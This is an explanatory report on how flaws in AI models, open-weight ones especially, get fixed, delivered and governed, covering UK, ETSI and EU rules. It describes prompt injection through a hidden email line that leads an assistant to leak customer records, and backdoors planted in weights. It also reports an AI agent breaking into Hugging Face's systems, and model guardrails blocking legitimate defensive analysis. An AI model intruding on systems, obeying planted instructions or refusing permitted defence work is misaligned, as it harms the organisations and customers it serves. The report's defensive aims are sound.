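Nobody can recall published weights, so much of the work that a hosted provider can leave until later has to happen before release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* identifies the two most important measures as controlling what goes into the training data and testing the model with full access to its weights.

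A developer can filter training data by removing documents on a dangerous subject, such as weaponising viruses, before training begins. Someone who later strips out the model's refusals gets a model that is willing to help but knows little about the subject. In research with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, the institute found that filtering could be over ten times more effective at resisting harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training, with no significant loss of performance. However, the institute helped to test the method it is rating, and the wider evidence is mixed. Casper and colleagues report that filtering seems to work for whole scientific fields, but not for narrow topics or for tendencies such as toxicity. One attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering out hacking is particularly awkward because people who defend computers need much the same knowledge. Like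 retraining on clean text, filtering is also unlikely to help against the hidden line in an email.

In a worst-case test, the developer fine-tunes its own model to be as harmful as possible and measures what it can do. Testing only the finished model would miss the modified versions that many downloaders will use. If the fine-tuned model is too dangerous, the developer can keep the weights private, which is no longer possible after release. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, OpenAI ran worst-case tests before releasing gpt-oss, and hundreds of versions without its safeguards appeared afterwards.

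A developer can also release a model in stages, for example by offering it only as a hosted service for some months before publishing the weights. During that time, the developer can watch for unexpected uses and fix flaws for everyone at once. But a hosted trial reveals only the flaws that its users come across, and those users can't retrain the model.

### Signatures, warnings and successor versions

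After release, a developer can help willing operators find the corrected weights and check that they are genuine. The Coalition for Secure AI (2025) recommends that developers sign their model files. The developer calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. The operator recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the file.

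A signature shows who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the weights are safe or current, so last year's flawed version will still pass. Compressing or fine-tuning a model changes the file, and the original signature no longer covers it. Whoever made the new version has to sign it and state which model it came from. Since 4-bit compressed files dominated SentinelLABS's survey, developers could help by publishing and signing their own compressed versions.

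Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes joint guidance that Microsoft and NVIDIA published in October 2026 for companies that run open-weight models. The guidance advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior" and to record the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk, because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". Two recent experiments support this. The security firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics card to put a backdoor into Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the model output a project's credentials when the trigger appeared. Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Ordinary tests would be unlikely to include either trigger.

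An advisory for model weights should list the fingerprints of the affected files, including common compressed versions, and the attack success rates before and after the repair. It should also suggest what users can do until they install the repair, because attackers can read the advisory too. A provider of hosted software can publish its advisory after the repair has reached everyone, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. With open weights, the developer has to use the advisory to persuade people to install the repair, so most copies will still be vulnerable when attackers learn about the flaw. The guidance therefore urges companies to assess new reports and act promptly.

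A hub can show a warning on the page of a flawed model and on the pages of descendants that name it as their source. For descendants that don't, the UK AI Security Institute points to methods of tracing a model's ancestry from its weights or hiding a watermark in them. People can get around these methods with some effort, and the institute thinks the main obstacle to using them will be building them into the hubs. Taking the file down slows its spread, but if the page disappears too, existing operators can no longer see the warning there. Even if the page stays up, the warning reaches only those who return to it. To reach the others, the program that runs the model could compare the file's fingerprint with a public list of flawed versions each time it starts, as long as the machine is online and its owner leaves the check switched on.

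The institute also suggests replacing a withdrawn model with a safer one to make the old one obsolete sooner. This probably works best if the successor is also more capable or cheaper to run, because even operators who ignore security notices would have a reason to switch. It does little about people who keep the old version because it accepts requests that the new one refuses.

The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance warns that retraining and redistributing weights may lag behind new threats. It advises companies to keep controls that they can update quickly: input filtering, output moderation, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight. On the day it learns of the hidden-line attack, the company using the email assistant could start requiring an employee to approve every reply that contains customer data. It could lift the rule once it has tested better weights. These controls don't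 depend on the developer, but they require someone to watch for reports of new attacks, which many of the hobbyists in the Ollama survey presumably don't do.

The two companies have since started working on repairs. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that on 1 December NVIDIA launched Model Risk Bench, a public set of tests and of further training methods to reduce the weaknesses the tests find. Hugging Face, which NVIDIA is expected to buy, is a contributor. Shared tools could shorten the time between a weakness being reported and a corrected model being released, but operators would still have to install the new version.

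### The case for open weights

The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) supports open weights but acknowledges that released weights are beyond the original developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Microsoft published the letter on 24 July, and more than 270 organisations had signed it by early August. The signatories argue that open models are nevertheless good for security. They also argue that relying solely on closed models is not inherently safe, because closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect and a few large providers create single points of failure.

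Their first argument is that outsiders can find and repair flaws. Many teams can examine an open model, develop safeguards for it and check one another's work, as they do with open-source software. The Linux Foundation (*Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI*) adds that people who depend on a model need to be able to understand and secure it. Research on repairs largely supports the first argument. Arif and colleagues' prefixes, Anand's edits and Huang and colleagues' backdoor experiments all used open-weight models, because outsiders cannot do such work without the weights. In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Sirisha Rambhatla of the TamperBench team also calls open models essential to research and accountability, and notes that the weaknesses may not be unique to them.

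The second argument is that operators need not wait for a vendor. EchoLeak remained open for about five months while Copilot's customers depended on Microsoft to fix it. A company running its own assistant could have stopped it from loading outside images the same afternoon it learned of the flaw. It can also choose which safeguards to apply. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. Straight Arrow News (*Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*) reports that Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but their guardrails blocked the work. It then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to contain the intrusion. OpenAI later traced the attack to two of its own models in an internal test. This is one case, and it concerns using a model for defence, not repairing a flawed one. Still, waiting for a vendor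 to adjust its filters would have delayed the response to the break-in.

The third is that no vendor can cut operators off. An organisation can keep running an open-weight model after the developer withdraws it or changes its terms (Shivam, *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*). A hospital or government office that has built its work around a model may value this more than quick updates.

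Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, disputes part of this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in its reply that he opposes a ban on open weights and agrees that they strengthen competition and give customers more control. But he doubts that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he writes that a capable model might help someone create a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence takes years. To settle the matter, he proposes mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells closed models and many of the signatories sell the chips, cloud services and tools that people use to run open ones.

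Open-weight models differ most from open-source software in how fixes are delivered. When an outsider fixes a flaw in vLLM, the maintainers merge the fix, and everyone who upgrades to the next release gets it. An outsider who repairs a model usually publishes a new set of weights alongside the model's many other descendants. Maintainers also can't easily combine two people's repairs. Arif and colleagues found that averaging two prefixes wiped out the first one's benefit. Openness lets many more people produce a fix, but each operator still has to find it, decide whether to trust it, and install it.

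For the email assistant, the supporters have a good case if the company has capable staff. The company bears the harm, can act on it at once and can't lose the model because of a supplier's decision. If a model gives real help towards a biological weapon, keeping a flawed copy harms people other than the person who keeps it. Once the files are public, that person is as safe from being cut off as the hospital is, and no developer can limit that protection to the hospital.

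## Installations that cannot take an update

A company may know about a corrected model, trust it and want it, but still be unable to install it. The new weights may not fit into the memory of an old offline machine, for example, or may not work with its old mail software. In other cases, a regulator may have to approve the change first, or the supplier may have gone out of business.

### Old software around the model

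Provision 11.1.1 of the UK's code of practice for AI security requires contingency plans for AI systems that cannot receive updates. Sotiropoulos gives four examples of such systems under that provision.

| Installation | Why it cannot take the update | Recommended controls |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated version of a chatbot | It is tied to an old customer database | Rate limits and more detailed logs |
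| Earlier version of a fraud detection model, with custom rules for one market | It runs on an old software platform | Isolation from other important systems, intrusion detection and closer monitoring |
| Old API gateway, the program that passes customers' requests to a hosted model | Sotiropoulos doesn't specify | Request filtering, strict authentication, monitoring and alerts |
| Older version of an open-weight model | It depends on outdated libraries | Sandboxing, which the developer recommends to its customers |

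The gateway's controls are probably the most effective of these. A gateway is ordinary software, and an attacker usually has to send it a particular kind of malformed request. Once an advisory has described the request, a filter in front of the gateway can block it.

The chatbot's controls are weaker. Neither a rate limit nor a log stops an attack that works the first time, although the company may later be able to use the log to identify which customers to warn. For the fraud model, isolation keeps an intruder on the old platform from reaching other systems. It doesn't stop a fraudster who has worked out which payments the old model lets through, because those payments arrive by the normal route. A newer model on a separate machine could check the same payments without any change to the old platform.

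A sandbox restricts a program to the files and connections it has been given. It limits the damage if an attacker takes over the model's server through an outdated library. But in one of the guide's scenarios, a law firm uses an open-weight model on confidential casework, and the model can read those files only if they are inside the sandbox, where the attacker could reach them too.

In the chatbot, fraud detection and open-weight examples, a better version of the model exists or could be made, but it is incompatible with the software around it. The company can fix this by replacing the customer database, so its controls only have to last until then. The guide's examples do not cover the case where no adequate fix for the weights exists. Replacing the database would not make the email assistant better at ignoring a hidden line, and rate limits and logs would have to stay in place indefinitely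 even though they were never likely to stop the attack. In that case the company has to limit what a successful attack can achieve, mainly by restricting the assistant's tools and data.

### Closed networks and small devices

The 8-billion-parameter model from the self-hosted example takes up about 5 GB when compressed to 4 bits per weight. Sending that file over a link of 1 megabit per second, which a remote site might have, takes about 11 hours. The device also needs room for two copies to keep the old one until the new one has passed its tests. A successor with twice as many parameters would need about 10 GB of memory for its weights alone, so it would not fit into a device with 8 GB.

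A small patch avoids most of this. The 4.71 MB prefix that Arif and colleagues trained for Llama-2-7B would arrive over the same link in about 38 seconds. But the device's software must be able to put the prefix before the user's text, and old software may not be able to. Arif and colleagues also didn't test the prefix against prompt injection.

The mail relay may be the best place to add protection for the offline email assistant. Because the relay is a separate machine, the company can install a current classifier there to check incoming mail, and a fixed rule that holds back any outgoing message with more than one customer's details. The old model remains vulnerable, but an instruction hidden in an email now has to get past the classifier, and stolen records have to get past the rule. An attacker could still extract one customer's records at a time.

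Closed networks are common in operational technology, the systems that control physical processes in places such as power stations and waterworks. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, including CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. It warns that some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work, and advises buyers to ask whether the product can run without continuous access to the vendor's cloud. A plant that disconnects such a device from the internet to protect it could lose the AI function as well as its updates.

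The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system and gives it no standing access to the plant's network. This also makes patching easier, because a model that works on exported data can run on an ordinary office server, where engineers can replace it without touching the machinery. According to CISA, language models are typically already in the business part of such organisations. The models inside the plant are mostly smaller ones that make predictions from sensor readings. Some run directly on the controllers, which makes them hard to update.

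### Plants that cannot stop

A waterworks can't shut down for an afternoon while an engineer tests a change to a model. The agencies recommend testing an AI system on separate equipment first, using simulated controllers where physical effects don't matter and real hardware later. But much industrial equipment is old, and a plant may have no spare to test on.

For installations that cannot take an update, the most useful advice in the guidance is about running the plant without the AI. Operators should be able to switch off AI features themselves, under conditions agreed with the vendor. Any process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, at thresholds the plant sets in advance. The incident response plan should explain how to bypass or replace the AI system. The agencies also recommend keeping a known good state, a saved version that staff can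 restore from a backup. This helps if someone has tampered with the model, but it doesn't fix a flaw that the saved version also has.

What a plant loses by switching a model off depends on what the model does. CISA describes a fictional model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. In a related example, such a model can only read plant data and make recommendations. If it had an unfixable flaw, the plant could return to fixed maintenance dates. It would lose the savings, but the generator would keep running. A model that adjusts machinery directly is much harder to do without, and the agencies warn that problems with one can escalate before operators notice them. They advise against letting AI control equipment without a person in the loop, and say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make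 safety decisions".

Manual control is a fallback only if staff still know how to do it. The agencies point out that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails, and recommend training them to check its output against other evidence, such as vibration and temperature sensors or their own senses. If a plant has run on AI for five years without practising manual control, its staff may be unable to take over. The guidance sets no timetable for patches and does not say how long a plant may keep running a flawed model with such safeguards in place.

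### Medical devices that need fresh approval

In the United States, a medical device maker must generally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining a diagnostic model can easily be such a change. The maker may therefore have repaired weights that the hospital's machine can run, but not yet have permission to release them.

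A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get permission for updates in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the plan's three parts: a list of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each one, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the maker can release the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol. The agency issued a new version of the guidance in August 2025, which covers all three main routes to market for such devices (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

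The plan can cover retraining on new data of the same kind, compatibility with new equipment or operating systems, and better performance for a particular group of patients within the approved use. It cannot change the device's intended use. The FDA also wants only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. Its hypothetical examples show how narrow the permission is:

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
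|---|---|---|
| Alarm software for intensive care | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within an agreed margin | Claiming that the retrained model can also predict a crisis before it starts |
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Use on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the agreed specification | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or directly by patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition, tested by the agreed method | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

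In the ventilator example, the maker had listed the change but could not use the plan because it was unable to follow the protocol. A maker that releases a significant change outside its plan risks legal action, including seizure of the devices.

Security flaws are hard to plan for under this scheme because the maker has to describe the repair before anyone has found the flaw. Suppose researchers discover that a faint pattern on a photograph makes the skin software classify a dangerous lesion as harmless. If the plan allows retraining on new photographs and the repaired model meets the agreed performance targets, the maker can probably release it immediately. The plan may not cover other repairs, such as a new filter that rejects suspicious photographs. A repaired model that resists the pattern could also fall below the agreed minimum if it misses slightly more real cancers, and the FDA would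 then have to decide whether the tradeoff is worthwhile. That delay is reasonable because the repair would protect against a rare attack but miss more cancers in ordinary patients.

Changes that don't significantly affect safety or effectiveness need only documentation, so a maker may be able to patch the software that serves a model much faster than the model itself. The FDA also expects makers to plan for updates from the start, and its *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) lists "secure and timely updatability and patchability" among five security objectives for devices, including those that contain AI. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that the timeline for patching an internet-connected device depends on whether the flaw could present an uncontrolled risk, roughly one that existing safeguards don't reduce to an acceptable level. A good compensating control can therefore give the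 maker more time to deliver the patch.

Even an authorised update may not reach every device or remain installed. The FDA asks manufacturers whether users will be able to opt out of updates and whether there is a plan for rolling them back.

### Models without a maintainer

A downloaded or installed model keeps running after its developer has closed or moved on to other products, but nobody trains it against new attacks. Researchers may keep finding attacks on its successors, and some of these will probably work on the old model too. A hosted model stops working when its provider closes, so its flaws can no longer be exploited.

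An operator's options depend on what it holds. If it has open weights, it can fine-tune the model itself, given the necessary skills, or pay someone else to do so. If the supplier delivered a sealed product, the operator may be unable to change anything inside it. The surrounding software also changes. vLLM's maintainers may keep fixing bugs in the server for years, but if a later version stops supporting the old model's format, the operator has to choose between a server with known flaws and a different model. The situation in Sotiropoulos's example, a model with outdated libraries, could easily arise this way.

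In May 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to replace ordinary software that is past the end of its support if they cannot bring it back into support, according to Computer Weekly. National Technology News' *NCSC urges organisations to prepare for ‘vulnerability patch wave’* describes the advice less strictly, as replacement or additional safeguards. Replacing a language model is often easier than replacing a factory controller, because many models accept the same kind of text input. Most of the work is testing, as Sheng and Lu's comparisons of model versions suggest, and redoing any fine-tuning.

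### Updating too soon or too late

The NCSC recommends updating by default. The Stack describes this as testing updates on the organisation's own systems, then applying them as soon as possible, ideally automatically and perhaps in phases. In The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warns that AI is helping people find large numbers of hidden flaws in quick succession, and that organisations will have to update quickly. Many were already slow to do so. Qualys' *Key Insights from the NCSC’s Vulnerability Management Guidance* (2024) reports that enterprises took about 22 days to patch a vulnerability, compared with 15 for small and medium-sized businesses.

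Hurried updates carry their own risks. According to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, some organisations will probably hesitate over automatic updates because these can disrupt operations and leave too little time for testing. In a plant, a repaired model that takes slightly longer to respond could miss the deadline of the process it controls. A more sensitive one could raise false alarms, which CISA lists as a cause of unnecessary downtime. Either problem could stop production even without an attack.

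A company can compare the two risks roughly. Testing an update for t days is worthwhile if

(q₀ − q₁) · C > (1 − (1 − p)^t) · L.

Here q₀ and q₁ are the chances that the update causes an outage without and with testing, C is the cost of an outage, p is the daily chance of a successful attack, and L is the loss from that attack. Suppose two weeks of testing reduce the chance of a £2 million outage from 5% to 1%, saving £80,000 on average. If the daily chance of a £5 million data theft is 0.1%, waiting two weeks costs about £70,000, so testing is just worth it. Once attackers start using the flaw and the daily chance rises to 1%, waiting costs about £660,000, and the company should install the update at once. A compensating control that stops nine in ten attacks would bring the cost back to about £70,000, and testing would be worth it again.

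These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate, especially p. The formula also assumes that the update removes the flaw. New weights may stop only some of the attacks, which makes waiting for them less harmful than the formula implies. A bad update to a model often causes no outage. The assistant keeps answering but misreads some requests it used to handle well, and the company may take weeks to notice. For these reasons, updating by default suits serving software better than weights. Sotiropoulos does suggest automatic updates for open weights, but with tests between download and deployment.

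An installation that can never take the update remains vulnerable for as long as it is in use. At 0.1% a day, the chance of at least one successful theft within a year is about 31%, and the expected loss is £1.5 million. Replacing the old customer database may be worth the money if it avoids several years of this risk, even if it looks expensive for avoiding two weeks.

### Accepting the risk on the record

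For his four examples, Sotiropoulos cites an NCSC principle that the organisation must own the risks of not updating. Qualys explains that this means senior management makes the decision, which is recorded with its reasons and a review date. The technicians who maintain the assistant can describe the flaw and the available controls, but they shouldn't have to decide alone whether the company can accept the possible loss of its customer records.

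The UK Department for Education's *Vulnerability management policy* requires a team that wants to leave a flaw unpatched to make a written request with the reason, the risk, the measures that reduce it, the difficulties of patching and a review date. The system's owner has to approve the request, and the exception goes into the risk register. Teams cannot use the lack of a fix from an upstream supplier as a reason to leave flaws in container images (packaged copies of a program and everything it needs to run). They have to find a secure image or build one themselves. A similar rule for model weights would be hard to apply without forcing many systems out of use, because a team that uses someone else's model would have to retrain the weights or switch to another model, which it can seldom do.

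For the offline email assistant, a useful entry would include the exact weights file, how often hidden instructions succeed in tests, the records the assistant can read, and the actions it can take. These details matter because the risk can grow even if the model stays the same. If someone later connects the assistant to the payment system, the managers' decision no longer covers what a hidden instruction could do, and they have to decide again before the connection goes live. They also have to decide again if a published attack raises the measured success rate from 1% to 40%.

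The record makes someone responsible, but it does not make the assistant safer. The people who accept the risk are often not those who would suffer most from it. A company can decide to bear its own losses from a data theft, but the customers whose addresses and invoices are in the database have no part in that decision. Similarly, a patient has no part in a hospital's decision to keep using a device with a known flaw.

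## Who must make, deliver and install a fix

Customers and patients who have no say in whether a flawed model stays in use depend on someone else having a duty to repair it. ETSI's baseline standard, EN 304 223, divides that duty between developers and system operators:

| Task | Who | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Provide security updates and patches "where possible", and notify operators | Developer | Shall |
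| Deliver those updates to end-users | Operator | Shall |
| Have contingency plans, particularly for when no update is possible | Developer | Shall |
| Tell operators about threats the developer cannot resolve | Developer | Shall |
| Pass those warnings on to end-users | Operator | Shall |
| Create, test and maintain an incident management plan and a recovery plan | Both | Shall |
| Be able to restore a known good state | Operator | Should |
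| Repeat security testing for every major update | Developer | Should |

In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A company that claims to follow the standard must do everything marked "shall", but the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract incorporates it. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Some standards have a stronger status under the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a law on the security of hardware and software products, but a European standard does not get this status automatically. If the EU's Official Journal lists a harmonised standard, authorities presume that products conforming to it meet the legal requirements it covers.

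ETSI sets no deadline for patches and doesn't specify how many years developers must provide them. It doesn't define "where possible", so a developer could stop when a repair is technically impossible or merely too expensive. The operator's duty to "deliver" updates fits software that each user installs. Employees who use the email assistant install nothing, so their company delivers an update by putting it into service.

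The developer is responsible for the contingency plan, but only the company can disconnect a self-hosted assistant from the customer database. The company needs a recovery plan, but restoring last week's version after a theft would also restore the flaw. Its general duty to manage security risks should lead it to plan for an unrepaired flaw, though ETSI doesn't state this explicitly.

### How the contingency clause changed

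The clause on undeliverable updates began as a duty to tell people about the problem. In May 2024, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) consulted on a draft code in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. Developers who couldn't provide an update were to have ways of "escalating issues to the wider community, particularly customers and other Developers". DSIT suggested that they publish bulletins in response to reported flaws.

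Under the final version, DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), developers instead need "mechanisms and contingency plans to mitigate security risks". ETSI copied the clause word for word. DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) gives little explanation for the change beyond a wish to clarify what developers must do.

Under the draft, a developer could have only published a bulletin. The final clause is stricter because it requires the developer to plan how to reduce the risk, but it no longer requires the developer to tell other developers. That is a real loss when competing models share a weakness, as with the two jailbreaks that CERT/CC found to work on eight services.

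Customers still get a warning under a separate ETSI provision, 5.1.3-2. Developers must tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, and operators must tell end-users. The warning should describe the risk, its possible effects and what the recipient can do. For the hidden line, a useful warning would give the measured attack success rate and advise the company not to let the assistant read customer records and send mail unsupervised.

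Under the 2024 draft, developers would have warned end-users as well as operators. Now employees get the warning only if their company passes it on. Nobody has to warn the people whose addresses are in the customer database, because they are not end-users, though ETSI recommends supporting them during and after an incident.

DSIT weakened two other parts of the draft that matter when no update arrives. Citing feedback, it turned the requirement to be able to restore a known good state into a recommendation. It also removed a recommendation to be ready to switch mission-critical systems to an alternative. A company can therefore meet every requirement in the standard without having an earlier version to restore or another system to switch to.

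### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's law has more force, but most of it does not apply yet. Most obligations start on 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's guidance. The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. Both go to the national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through ENISA's Single Reporting Platform. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. If it doesn't do so in time, the response team can inform them instead.

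The European Union defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. "Susceptibility" seems broad enough to include a model's tendency to follow hidden instructions. But a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission, so a researcher's demonstration is not enough. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers through EchoLeak, so a similar discovery today would probably not trigger the duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities.

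The timetable also covers flaws that have no complete fix. The final report is due 14 days after a "corrective or mitigating measure" becomes available, and a new filter could count as one. Until a measure exists, authorities share the details only with those who need them. This hides the flaw from attackers, but also from operators elsewhere who might want to restrict their own assistants.

From December 2027, manufacturers must also handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected time in use if that is shorter. They must state the end date when they sell the product. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer. Updates must be free unless the manufacturer and a business customer agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. Five years is a long time for a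 language model, since ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. A manufacturer may argue that nobody expects to use its model for that long, but the offline assistant shows that some customers do.

Where technically feasible, manufacturers must deliver security updates separately from new features. A corrected image decoder can easily be delivered on its own, but new weights are harder to separate because they can change answers that have nothing to do with security. A manufacturer may stop repairing old versions if their users can move to the latest one free of charge and without paying to adapt their equipment. If a new model needs more memory than a customer's machine has, the customer would have to pay for an upgrade, so the manufacturer would have to keep repairing the old model.

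Nobody can eliminate a language model's susceptibility to prompt injection, but a company may still be able to sell an email assistant in the EU. Orrick explains that some risk may remain if the manufacturer has dealt with it well enough to meet the Act's requirements. Otherwise, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose, which could mean selling an assistant that drafts replies but cannot send them. The manufacturer is not allowed to use its own risk tolerance or costs to decide how much risk is acceptable. ETSI is more lenient because it lets operators consider cost and corporate risk tolerance when choosing controls.

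Manufacturers will also have to test their products regularly, updating the tests rather than repeating the same ones. This requirement suits AI models well, because attackers adapt.

### Hosted services and open-source models

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act generally doesn't cover an assistant that employees open in a browser without installing anything. If the provider supplies an add-in for the company's mail program that can't work without the provider's model, the Act treats the remote processing as part of the product, provided that the add-in's manufacturer developed it or had it developed. If the manufacturer rents a model from an unrelated company, the Act doesn't cover the model. The manufacturer is then responsible for a product whose main weakness is in a model it can't change.

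Cloud services above a certain size also have security duties under another EU law, the NIS2 Directive. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* reports an industry complaint that some services may have to comply with both laws for the same processing.

The Act covers open-source software only if someone supplies it commercially. A volunteer who gives a model away and earns nothing from it is not a manufacturer. Hosting files on an open repository does not count as supplying them, so a hub such as Hugging Face has no duty to repair what others upload. An organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use is a "steward", which must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) adds that stewards must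 report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in development.

It is less clear how this applies to open-weight models. The definition of open-source software requires public source code and a licence that lets people freely use, modify and redistribute it. Many developers publish weights without the training data or training code, and some licences forbid certain uses. If a free model falls outside the definition and its release counts as commercial, its developer could have the full duties of a manufacturer.

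Large companies may benefit most from the exemption. According to Orrick, a company that sells software and gives away an almost identical "community version" has only a steward's duties for the free version. The Commission's guidance is not binding. Orrick says the Commission adopted it on 27 July 2026, but according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, the Commission will formally adopt it once every language version is ready.

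### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act has its own duties to correct a flawed system, mainly for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of them. The National Law Review gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the general application date did not change. Together, the two laws produce this timetable:

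| Duty | Who | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents and possible corrective measures | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Manufacturers of software and hardware products | 11 September 2026 |
| Repair vulnerabilities throughout the support period | Manufacturers of software and hardware products | 11 December 2027 |
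| Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system that breaks the rules | Providers | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products |
| Follow instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if it becomes dangerous | Deployers of high-risk systems | The same two dates |

Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system does not comply with the Act must take corrective action immediately and inform distributors and deployers. Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. The deployer must therefore act even if the provider has no fix. This duty is closer to a contingency plan than any ETSI requirement that names operators.

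An assistant that answers questions about invoices is unlikely to be high-risk. It probably becomes high-risk if the company starts using it to rank emailed job applications, and an applicant could hide an instruction in their email telling the assistant to rank them first. An open-source licence does not exempt a high-risk system. Developers of open general-purpose models are exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

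High-risk products that meet the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements also count as meeting the AI Act's, if the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the required level of protection. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover medical devices, because the European Union regulates them separately.

### Four cases that strain the division

If the company fine-tunes an open-weight model on its old correspondence, it becomes a developer as well as an operator under the UK code. The 2024 draft defined a developer as whoever creates a model, and DSIT later added those who adapt one, to reflect how people use open-source models. The company is then responsible for providing its own patches "where possible", though it may employ nobody who can make them.

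Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a person who substantially modifies a product becomes its manufacturer only if they also make it available to others, so a company that keeps the modified model for its own staff does not. The company also avoids the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models. The Commission's 2025 guidelines apply those duties only to changes that use roughly a third or more of the original training compute, and training on office correspondence uses far less.

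A software firm that sells the fine-tuned assistant, by contrast, is a manufacturer and must handle vulnerabilities in the whole product, including the weights it took from someone else. When it finds a flaw in a component, it must report the flaw to the component's maintainer and share any fix it has developed. Sharing a fix may help less with weights than with code, because repairs to weights are hard to merge.

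The European Union does not treat a security update as a substantial modification if it only lowers the risk and leaves the product's purpose unchanged. It is hard to show that an update to an AI model only lowers the risk, because training meant to stop one attack may weaken another safeguard. The firm would need to test more than the flaw it set out to fix.

Operators can refuse a patch. According to the copy of the Act on Springlex, manufacturers generally have to turn on automatic security updates by default where such updates are applicable, but users can opt out. The product has to meet the security requirements on the assumption that its users have installed the necessary updates, so an operator that declines one takes on much of the responsibility, though the Act does not punish it for that. The operator may have good reasons, such as the regressions that Sheng and Lu found between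 model versions. A refusal is defensible if the operator has tested the update on its own work, put compensating controls in place and set a date to review the decision, but not if nobody read the update notice.

A reseller between the developer and the user can unknowingly stop news of a flaw from getting through. DSIT considers firms that only sell models unlikely to be in the scope of its code, and ETSI has no role for them. If the developer notifies the reseller and the reseller tells nobody, the operator never learns of the flaw, and neither party has clearly broken the standard. The Cyber Resilience Act is better here because it gives distributors duties. A distributor that learns of a vulnerability must inform the manufacturer, and it must stop selling a product that it has reason to believe breaks the requirements. If it sells the product under its own name, as a consultancy might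 with another company's assistant, it takes on all the manufacturer's duties, including repairs.

The last case is a developer that no longer exists. A manufacturer that is about to close must inform the authorities and, as far as possible, its users. An importer that learns of the closure must do the same. These notices give operators time to look for a replacement, but nobody else takes on the duty to write patches. The rule that updates must remain available for ten years is of little use once the company that hosted them has closed. The operator then has to manage the flaw alone, whatever role it had before.

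### What contracts can add

Contracts can fill some of these gaps. ETSI recommends that agreements with cloud providers support an organisation's security duties, and that contracts with end-users state what help the users will get after an incident. It also recommends checking that outside parties responsible for a risk can deal with it. ETSI leaves the terms of each contract to those who sign it.

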